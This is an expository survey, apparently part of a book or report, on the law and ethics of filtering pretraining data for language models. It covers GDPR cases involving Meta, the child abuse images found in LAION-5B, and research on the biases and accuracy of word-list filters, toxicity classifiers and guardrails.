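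The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, lists the improvements Meta had made, which included notifying its users, giving them more time, making its objection form easier to use, and updating its filters and risk assessments. Users could also keep their posts out of training by making them private. The regulator neither banned the training nor declared it lawful, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

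Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organization, had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later. The law firm Freshfields, which welcomes the decision, explains the reasoning in *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025). The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate economic interest in developing AI and that a model needs a broad range of European data to reflect Europe's languages and cultures. On necessity, they accepted that Meta could not fully anonymize the posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta can use public Facebook and Instagram data for AI training*. In balancing Meta's interests against those of users, they gave weight to the objection form, which they thought an average user could manage, and to the six weeks users had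 to decide.

The consumer group also relied on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data across their services. The court held that Meta could put Facebook and Instagram posts into one corpus because it did not link posts by the same person.

Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, is much more critical of the judgment. Pesch, a law professor, spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one from the consumer group's side. Both told her that the judges had seemed inclined to rule against Meta on the Digital Markets Act and then reversed themselves overnight. She also objects that the judgment relies on informal statements by a Meta manager and never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model that Meta was training. She argues that the court could not properly assess the risks without knowing what people would use the model for.

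Her most damaging point is that some people cannot object. Meta's objection form covers only what users post from their own accounts. If a woman writes publicly about her brother's divorce, she can object but he cannot, whether or not he has an account. When the court weighed the competing interests, it relied heavily on the ability to object as a safeguard, and he doesn't have it.

The ruling is also provisional, because the judges made only the quick assessment that emergency proceedings allow. A full trial could end differently. Even so, it changed what regulators did. Pesch reports that Hamburg's data protection authority announced at the hearing that it would try to stop Meta in Germany, then dropped the plan after the judgment to keep the European position consistent.

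Other courts have added little on the main question. In June 2025 an Amsterdam court barred Meta from using the data of a man who had objected, until the court decided his case. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* explains that the court acted mainly because training could not be reversed, and did not rule on the underlying legal issues. In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed an application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long to claim urgency. MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025) reports that SOMI cites the ruling as support for its view that Meta broke the GDPR, but a dismissal for lateness doesn't settle whether Meta did.

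### Health data and other sensitive facts

The nurse's post is a harder case than most Facebook posts because it describes someone's health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

A web crawl inevitably picks up sensitive data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if even one sensitive item lacks an exception. The EDPB repeats this rule in its Opinion but does not work out what it means for training. Applied literally, the rule would exclude nearly every corpus made from the web.

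The Cologne court found two ways around this prohibition. For users who write about their own health or politics in a public post, the judges applied the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. For sensitive facts about other people, they drew on an earlier case on search engines and held that the prohibition takes effect only when the person asks for removal. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges were unsure enough about this second step to say they would refer it to the Court of Justice in a full trial.

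On that reasoning, a developer could keep the nurse's post until her patient suspected it existed, found it and complained. Freshfields defends the approach, arguing that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. That is a serious practical argument, but it is better addressed to a legislature than to a court interpreting a prohibition. Pesch points out that companies could use a general-purpose model for decisions such as hiring, where sensitive data can introduce unintended bias.

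A later Austrian case makes the Cologne reasoning look less secure. JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta's personalized ads unlawful* (2025) describes a December 2025 ruling by Austria's Supreme Court in favor of the privacy activist Max Schrems in a dispute about Meta's personalized advertising. Meta had argued that it did not collect sensitive data intentionally and could not technically separate it from other data. The court rejected both arguments and ordered Meta to keep sensitive data apart, according to Marchandon's Reuters report. The decision doesn't carry over directly to training, because advertising depends on profiles of individuals in a way that training does not, but a developer who says it never meant to collect health data is making much the same argument as Meta.

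In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to allow leftover sensitive data in training sets. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort.

### Deletion after training

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. If the patient does find the post, the developer can delete it from the corpus in seconds. But if a model has already trained on the post, the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars.

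Whether the developer must do anything to the model depends on whether it contains personal data. This question resembles the copyright dispute over memorized lyrics. The EDPB accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting or accidentally revealing someone's data is insignificant. Regulators have to assess each model separately.

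If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model, and the earlier violation should not affect its later use. If the model is not anonymous, regulators decide case by case how far the violation affects its use. This gives developers a strong reason to reduce personal data before training, as many say they do.

Researchers are working on "unlearning", which means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The Board mentions it only as an optional safeguard. Meta's objection form affects only future training. Pesch adds that a model may invent false statements about a real person. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but deleting training data cannot remove a false statement that was never in it.

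### Child sexual abuse material and LAION-5B

Developers can argue under privacy law that their purposes and safeguards justify using personal data, but they have almost no room to argue this for child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, and a developer cannot defend itself by showing that they were useful or carefully handled. The prohibition matters most for models trained on images.

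The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a dataset from the non-profit LAION that listed the web addresses and captions of some 5.8 billion images. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, began checking it for child sexual abuse images. That December, Thiel (2023) reported about 3,200 suspected images in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Outside organizations had confirmed just over 1,000 of them.

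Most US institutions have no legal right to view child abuse images, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, so Thiel's team relied on perceptual hashing. Software such as PhotoDNA turns an image into a digital fingerprint that changes little if someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. Child protection organizations keep lists of fingerprints from known abuse images, and a match identifies a copy without anyone having to view it.

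Thiel's count is a minimum because matching finds only images that have already been identified and cannot check those that have disappeared from the web. The researchers also examined only a small part of the training data behind today's models, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

How much these images affected the models is less certain. The confirmed cases amounted to about one in every 5.8 million entries. A model can also combine what it learns from lawful pictures of children and lawful adult pornography, so removing every illegal image would not guarantee that it cannot produce more. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group nonetheless thought the images probably made harmful outputs easier to generate, and that the group stressed the renewed harm to victims who appear in the data repeatedly. That harm is reason enough to remove the images,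 regardless of their effect on the model.

LAION withdrew its datasets as soon as the findings came out. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training. LAION removed 2,236 links with help from Stanford and child protection groups in Canada and the United Kingdom, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Thiel praised the work but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Cleaning the list could not change models already trained on the old one or recall copies people had downloaded.

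Other developers face the same difficulty in checking their own data. A company would normally test its filter by collecting examples and counting the misses, but it is not allowed to keep examples of illegal content. Testing a finished model is also legally risky, because the tester may create an illegal image. Outsiders know even less, since some developers' public summaries omit how they deal with illegal content.

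More cases have been reported since. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported more than 120 images of known victims in NudeNet, a dataset researchers had used to train software for detecting nudity. During 2025 Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its AI training data to the US clearinghouse for such reports. Amazon said it had removed the material before training and had deliberately set its scan to flag too much, so many of the reports were probably false positives. The clearinghouse said the reports lacked the details investigators need about where the material came from.

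In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting approved developers and child protection organizations test models for this ability without committing a crime. This would deal with one of the main obstacles to checking in the UK.

### Filtering rules borrowed from the courts

Fingerprint lists work because someone has already decided which images are illegal, but no such list exists for private or offensive text. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) looked for the nearest equivalent in the courts, which have long had to decide what to leave out when publishing documents about real people. The team collected about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and government text from 35 sources, including judgments, contracts and statutes. It then studied how officials had edited this text and tested whether software could learn from their choices.

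The team found that nearly all courts protect children's identities and do not normally publish bank account numbers, dates of birth or national identity numbers. US federal courts apply the rule on birth dates even if the date is already public elsewhere. A developer could copy these rules directly. In 2022 that would have been progress, because none of the five well-known corpus projects the team reviewed filtered explicitly for sensitive personal information.

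Beyond these basics, countries disagree. The table gives the rules as Henderson and colleagues described them in 2022.

| Courts | Names in civil cases | Adult criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Public unless a judge seals the case | Names are public and almost always stay so |
| Canada | Usually public | Public, but courts may seal them after a period of good behaviour |
| China | Public, except in certain kinds of case | Public since 2016 |
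| Germany | Judgments omit all identifying information | Confidential three to five years after the sentence ends |

A German court would therefore remove names that an American court considers important to publish. Henderson and colleagues suggest using the US rules as a minimum and looking to other countries for stricter ones. That works for a developer who wants to improve on doing nothing, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. A corpus that names everyone convicted in Ohio contains information that German law would eventually hide if they had been convicted in Cologne.

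Courts also make exceptions according to context, and experiments in teaching a model to recognize them were encouraging. US immigration judgments name some applicants and use initials for others. The researchers hid the names and trained a small model to predict which paragraphs called for initials. It scored about 80% on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers added a sentence about torture or asylum to unrelated biographies, the model became more likely to recommend hiding the name. A sentence about a criminal offence had the opposite effect. Both results match US regulations, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden words.

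A standard tool designed for medical privacy did much worse when the researchers ran it on disability decisions from two US agencies, flagging virtually every one. Yet the agencies had made different choices about naming doctors. About 26% of the Labor Department's decisions named one, compared with 0.36% of those from the veterans' appeals board. The researchers suggest that the public has more reason to know doctors' names in workers' compensation cases because fraud by doctors is more common there. A filter that removes every doctor's name would erase that distinction.

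Offensive language proved even harder to filter. Judges and lawyers may quote slurs as evidence but may not use them as insults. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the US Supreme Court quoted a law against interracial marriage when striking it down. Four common toxicity filters gave that quotation scores between 0.52 and 0.94, where 1 means certainly toxic. They gave only 0.26 to 0.54 to a passage from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Court denied citizenship to the descendants of enslaved Africans. A developer using these filters could easily delete the civil rights judgment and keep the racist one.

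Copying the courts' rule on quotation has a drawback. A reader of the whole judgment can see why a judge repeated a slur, but some models of the time trained on passages of only 512 tokens, which might contain the slur without the explanation. Newer models read much longer passages, so the problem has shrunk. Passage length also affected the filters. When the team took 5,000 sentences that one filter had rated as toxic and added the two sentences before and after each, the scores fell by more than 50 percentage points on average. They fell even for some sentences that were clearly offensive in any context.

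## Do filters and people agree on which text is harmful?

Most pretraining filters for harmful text screen for hateful or abusive language and sexual content. Many people would also exclude private details, instructions for crimes or political propaganda, which these filters mostly don't screen for. Even on hateful and sexual text, filters disagree with one another and with human readers. The toxicity filters that scored *Loving v. Virginia* as more toxic than *Dred Scott* were trained on examples of abuse. One of the best-known corpora was instead filtered with a list of forbidden words, a much cruder method.

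### The word list behind C4

Google researchers made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from Common Crawl's archive for April 2019. They dropped very short pages, pages that did not seem to be in English, and pages containing any word from a public list called "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally created to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. It includes "sex", so the filter removed pages about sex education as well as pornography.

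Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 made with and without the list. Filtering with the list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. The 30 million removed documents contained 42 billion tokens, more than a fifth of the text. On average they were about three times as long as the documents that remained, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

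The team then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of removed pages and judged 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. They therefore agreed with the list on most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

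The list removed documents in some dialects much more often than in others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to US census data. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are estimates based on wording and do not identify who wrote a page. A model trained on tweets may also misjudge longer documents, though only a very large error could produce a gap of this size by itself.

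African American English accounts for 0.07% of the documents in C4. Restoring everything the blocklist removed would raise that share to only about 0.11%, which still would not make C4 representative. Most of the shortage must therefore come from earlier steps or from the crawl itself.

Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to filter web text. A listed word can be harmless, and some slurs are much less offensive when members of the group they target use them about themselves. Hateful writing can also avoid every word on the list.

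Some harm comes from patterns across many documents. A filter that examines one page at a time cannot detect these patterns, because each page may be unobjectionable. In C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words are positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mention "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built on C4 showed a bias in the same direction, although the researchers did not establish that the corpus caused it.

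### Eight ways to choose text

Blocklists are one of eight strategies that Stranisci and Hardmeier found in their survey of 55 technical reports. Some of the eight involve selecting good sources, without checking for harm directly.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | The developer uses only collections that researchers already trust. | BERT's Wikipedia articles and books |
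| Document seeding | Signals from web users determine which pages to collect. | OpenWebText's upvoted Reddit links |
| Quality filter | A classifier keeps text that resembles a reference collection. | GPT-3's filter for Common Crawl |
| Toxicity classifier | A model scores text for abuse. | Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI |
| Word rules | Software removes text that contains listed words. | C4 |
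| Address blocklist | Software removes everything from listed websites. | RefinedWeb, the corpus for the Falcon models |
| Human involvement | People choose sources or label examples. | BigScience, which held events where language researchers listed websites worth crawling |
| Safety policy | The developer applies its own internal standards. | Google's Gemini |

The reports for ten other models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no strategy. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that disclosure had declined. Developers of the earliest models hardly considered harmful text. After researchers criticized web corpora around 2021, several teams published their filters, and C4 became available in filtered and unfiltered versions. Many later reports have only a sentence or two on filtering. The report for Google's Gemma says that rules and classifiers removed harmful or low-quality content,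 a description too vague for anyone outside Google to test.

The pair also tested seven filters on text about real people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. In each sample, they matched about 128,000 mentions of people to entries in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove.

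The C4 list, which later researchers call the Shutterstock list, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people the study classes as post-colonial, a category that includes minorities such as African Americans, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. The Hatebase word list and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions of every group. All five filters removed the largest share of mentions from a group of women, though for one classifier the gap was small, at 0.13% against 0.11%.

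Part of the gap comes from filters removing what their makers wanted to remove. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation. A developer who wants no pornography in the corpus will accept that result, but it leaves a less complete sample of women than of men.

The filters also differed in what they flagged. The toxicity classifier profanity-check flagged 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The Shutterstock list matched mostly sexual words, most often "dick", which is also a man's name. Hatebase matched words such as "slave" and "blacks", but also the phrase "married to".

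### The 2026 audit

In a larger comparison published in June 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use. The filters were the Shutterstock and Hatebase word lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails, all of similar size, were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge.

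The researchers ran the seven filters on sentences from about 103,000 Common Crawl documents. They collected 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, and another 257,210 from the same documents that no filter flagged.

To measure agreement, the audit uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Two systems that each flag very little will agree on most sentences even if they flag at random, because both will usually pass them. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the actual agreement, then divides the result by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

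kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The audit's two human annotators gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences they read, but their kappa was only 0.46. That implies they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, so their agreement was 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 28.

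MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, the highest in the audit. Llama Guard's kappa was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Among the filters, only the Shutterstock list agreed much with the guardrails, at about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. It is a list of rude words, a decade-old kind of tool, yet it agreed with these modern language models more than two trained classifiers did. These systems may agree most readily on sexual vocabulary, and high agreement doesn't show that either system in a pair is right.

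The guardrails also marked as unsafe between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences that every filter had passed. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which reflects Meta's usage policy, the source of its categories. Nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's were for "politically sensitive" topics. MD-Judge mostly flagged toxic language or the portrayal of groups, the area that three of the four filters were supposed to cover. The flags differed because each developer had decided in advance what would count as harm.

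The audit's main finding is about which people the flagged sentences mention. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged, except for HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
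| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

These rates are so high because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Among those sentences, Llama Guard flagged 38% of the ones about transgender people, 1.8 times its rate for the ones about cisgender people. It would not necessarily flag 38% of all text about transgender people.

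The three guardrails and the Shutterstock list all flagged transgender people and women more often. The other filters did not clearly follow this pattern. Hatebase flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, because its slurs target other groups. Stranisci and colleagues describe the result as erasure by filters and guardrails in general, but most of their evidence about pretraining concerns a single word list.

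The 99.3% rate for Central America may reflect many similar sentences, such as adult advertisements, more than how the region is generally written about. Only 9,975 sentences mentioned any world region in a form the researchers could use, so a few repetitive websites could have a large effect.

A higher rate doesn't by itself prove that a system is biased, either. If the web contains more pornographic writing about women than about men, an accurate pornography filter will flag more sentences about women. Somebody had to read the sentences to find out whether the systems were making mistakes.

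### What the annotators would keep

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also describe any harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

These figures are not error rates for filters in general. The researchers deliberately included a large share of sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and such sentences are likely to be difficult. Two students from one research group cannot represent the range of opinion about offensive language, and their kappa of 0.46 shows that even they often differed. All the text was in English, and the students saw single sentences, while many developers score whole documents.

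The students also had a different task from a toxicity filter, which estimates whether text is offensive. They weighed the harm of keeping the text against the harm of losing it, so a student could find a sentence offensive and still vote to keep it. Some of the 88.5% is therefore disagreement about what to do with offensive text, and a more accurate classifier would not resolve that disagreement.

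Their written reasons show what they were weighing. The researchers grouped the comments by subject and counted the sentences to which each applied.

| Subject | Harm if the text stays | Harm if the text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Presents sex workers as products (41) | Makes sex workers less visible (22) |
| Race | Objectifies people by race (32) | Leaves a group less represented (37) |
| Politics | Spreads a slanted account (17) | Loses a political viewpoint (54) |
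| Risky behaviour | Gently encourages it (35) | Loses practical information (76) |
| Hate | Spreads hate speech or discrimination (14) | Loses first-person testimony (16) |

The annotators' most common concern was losing practical information. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which an annotator wanted to keep for people with the condition. The filters also missed text that annotators would have removed. All four passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets that one student considered an invitation to use the drug.

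The four filters passed two other advertisements, one for webcam performers and one for call girls in Hyderabad, and the three guardrails flagged both. The annotators decided to remove the first because it objectified sex workers and to keep the second because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Either argument would fit either advertisement, so a developer who trained a classifier on these two labels would be teaching it a distinction that the text does not contain.

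### Whose writing counts as "quality"

Even a quality filter, which is supposed to remove spam and gibberish, depends on the examples of good writing its developer chooses. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, then favoured web pages that resembled the first group.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. School newspapers allow a fairly controlled comparison because the writers are similar in age and write in the same genre, and census data describes the areas where they live.

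Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only about 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

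Subject matter had a much stronger effect. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. If the same pattern holds for forum posts, the nurse's account of the overdose would lose points for being in the first person.

Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the classifier's score tracked other kinds of quality. The classifier rated articles from unreliable news outlets as highly as those from reliable ones. For English exam essays, the topic predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

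Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to adults in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners said about their work and location, and tested ten quality and English-language filters. When they simulated deleting the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a filter like GPT-3's removed a third of home inspectors' pages. A filter trained only on pages popular on Reddit particularly favoured game developers and software engineers. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality classifiers and scoring models.

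Language filters had their own regional pattern of removals. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, although the study included only pages that another tool had already identified as probably English. Some of the pages mixed English with another language or repeated the text in translation. In other cases, the names of people, places or products caused the filter to misidentify the language.

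Other results might surprise critics of filtering. Individuals' pages survived more often than those of companies and other organizations, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted that the organizations' polished prose would score higher. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. The researchers also point out that some writers would welcome removal because they don't want their pages used for training.

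Quality filters are also poor substitutes for harm filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier included two quality filters in their test of seven filters. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The one based on Reddit links removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. Flagged text was therefore more likely than average to be kept, plausibly because hateful text can be fluent and well edited, and low-quality text such as broken product descriptions usually isn't hateful.

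Developers sometimes rely on a quality filter in place of a toxicity filter. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss multilingual model, reports that the team did not run its toxicity filter on web text that a classifier had selected for educational value, because it considered that text already filtered. This may be safer than relying on a filter for resemblance to Wikipedia, since a filter for educational value is much more selective, but a filter for educational value still doesn't test for harm.

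### Why an accurate filter can be mostly wrong

When harmful documents are rare, most of the text a good filter removes can be acceptable, even if everyone agrees on what is harmful. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a filter removes 95% of the harmful documents and 1% of the acceptable ones.

- The corpus contains 400,000 harmful documents. The filter removes 380,000 and misses 20,000.
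- The other 399.6 million documents are acceptable. The filter removes 1% of them, about 4 million.

More than nine out of ten documents the filter removes are false positives, even though it classifies about 99% of documents correctly. For most removals to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to below 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful text is. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites an estimate that 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech, based on a sample of 1% of the archive's files. If 4% of the documents in the example were harmful, the same filter would remove 15.2 million harmful documents and 3.8 million acceptable ones, so about 80% of its removals would be correct. A broad definition of harm therefore makes a filter look more accurate, because some of its false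 positives then count as correct removals.

Developers cannot tell from a filter's results how much text is actually harmful. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over roughly 500 million documents, and those it rated as harmful contained 5.5% of the tokens. That share includes any false positives and leaves out any harmful text the classifier missed. False positives are especially likely to outnumber real cases in the most serious categories of harm, because those are usually the rarest.

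A developer could run a second filter on everything the first one flags and remove only what both flag. In the invented example, a second filter with the same accuracy would leave 361,000 correct removals and only 40,000 false positives, if the two filters made their mistakes independently. But they may make the same mistakes. For example, a word list and a language model that both react to sexual vocabulary will both flag the sex education page.

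People could also check the flagged documents. At one minute each, the 4.4 million documents in the example would take one person about 40 working years, which a large company could afford. At the same flag rate, the flagged documents in a pool as big as Olmo 3's with duplicates removed would take nearly 1,000 working years.

Accepting the 4 million false positives without further checks is reasonable if the errors are spread evenly, because they amount to just 1% of the corpus. Many developers would accept them for that reason, but C4's errors were not spread evenly. Suppose that 400,000 of the 400 million documents are in one dialect and the filter wrongly removes 40% of them. The dialect loses 160,000 documents, but a developer who looked only at the overall loss would miss this because those documents are only 0.04% of the corpus.

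The Apertus team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, which spread the losses across languages. With a single cut-off score for all languages, a classifier that happened to score Polish higher than German would have removed more Polish text, even if that text was no more toxic. But the filter removes 5% of a language's documents whether 1% or 10% of them are toxic, and it doesn't protect dialects within a language.

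### The case for filtering anyway

Supporters of filtering can accept all of this and still prefer a filtered corpus. A false positive usually removes one page among hundreds of millions, and other pages often contain the same facts. If the filter misses a harmful document, the model may learn something its developer would regret. Which mistake is worse depends on the type of text. Losing some harmless fiction to a filter for sexual content matters less than losing medical advice, and most people would tolerate many false positives from a filter for detailed instructions on making a weapon.

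The argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot check the models' answers. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) argues that safety work on open models must therefore begin with thoroughly filtering the data. Altemir Marinas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and built a search engine for training corpora so that people can inspect their contents.

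The annotators in the 2026 audit were sceptical of most removals but did want some text removed. They identified text that sold sex workers as products, objectified women of colour or encouraged drug use, and the filters had missed much of it. Women and minorities can be harmed both when a filter removes pages about them and when a model learns from pages that demean them.

Most of the critics want better filters. Dodge and colleagues reject blocklists but don't ask developers to train on everything, and Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable. Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers publish how often their word lists flag text about different groups, and that they consult members of those groups. Publishing the rates would be fairly easy, but consultation is harder because members of a group may disagree with each other, as the two advertisements suggest.

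There is almost no disagreement about some material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers share filters that remove content such as child sexual abuse material and biological weapons protocols, since no developer benefits from having it in a corpus. It also warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, error-prone and slow, which is another reason to share the work.

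In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that filtering can effectively limit some unwanted abilities. They list several obstacles: cost, filtering errors, damage to dataset quality, the web's many languages and cultural bias in deciding what to remove. They also accept that whether data is harmful depends on its context. In their assessment, filtering seems to work better for removing a broad field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow kind of behaviour. This is a reason not to expect too much of toxicity filters, because rudeness and prejudice are ways of writing that appear in text on every subject.

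## Does removing harmful text give a safer model?

Even a perfect toxicity filter might not produce a safer model. A model trained on the filtered corpus would probably write less abuse, because pretraining teaches it to continue text the way its corpus does. But a chatbot also has to recognize abuse, for instance when it moderates a forum, and developers train it further before release. Whether a document belongs in the corpus may therefore depend on how the finished model behaves, which researchers can't learn by reading the document. They have to train several models on corpora that differ in one respect and compare the results.

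### What a cleaner corpus costs

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. This was the largest published experiment of its kind at the time, though each model had only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

For the toxicity tests, the team started from a copy of C4 without its word-list filter. Perspective, a widely used classifier trained on forum comments, scored each document from 0 to 1. The team removed documents above a chosen score and trained a model on the rest. It then gave the model prompts likely to provoke abuse and used Perspective to score the output. To measure how well each model recognised hate speech, the team fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on a small set of labelled examples and tested it on new ones.

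The table compares each model with one trained on the whole corpus.

| Documents removed from C4 | Share of C4 left | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
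| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and made the model about 5% worse at recognizing toxicity. Most of that loss came from hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. On the hardest set of these examples, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The model also answered questions slightly worse, even on subjects unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller corpus could explain this, but a model trained without the least toxic documents also had a smaller corpus, and it answered questions better.

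C4's original word list was less efficient than the Perspective classifier. The list removed 21% of the text to reduce toxic output by 26%, while Perspective achieved nearly the same reduction by removing 14%. Filtering out the lowest-quality text raised toxic output by up to 11%, but filtering out the highest-quality text raised it too, and the quality classifier's single measure cannot explain both results.

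Longpre and colleagues recommend against filtering, even though the table shows that it reduces toxic output much more than it worsens other results. They would keep the toxic text so that the model learns to recognize it, and rely on later training to stop the model from writing it. That advice depends on how well later training works, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also used Perspective both to select the documents and to score the outputs, so some of the improvement may come from the model avoiding words that Perspective rates as toxic.

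### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, on the same C4 text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. 4chan's share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models on each mixture.

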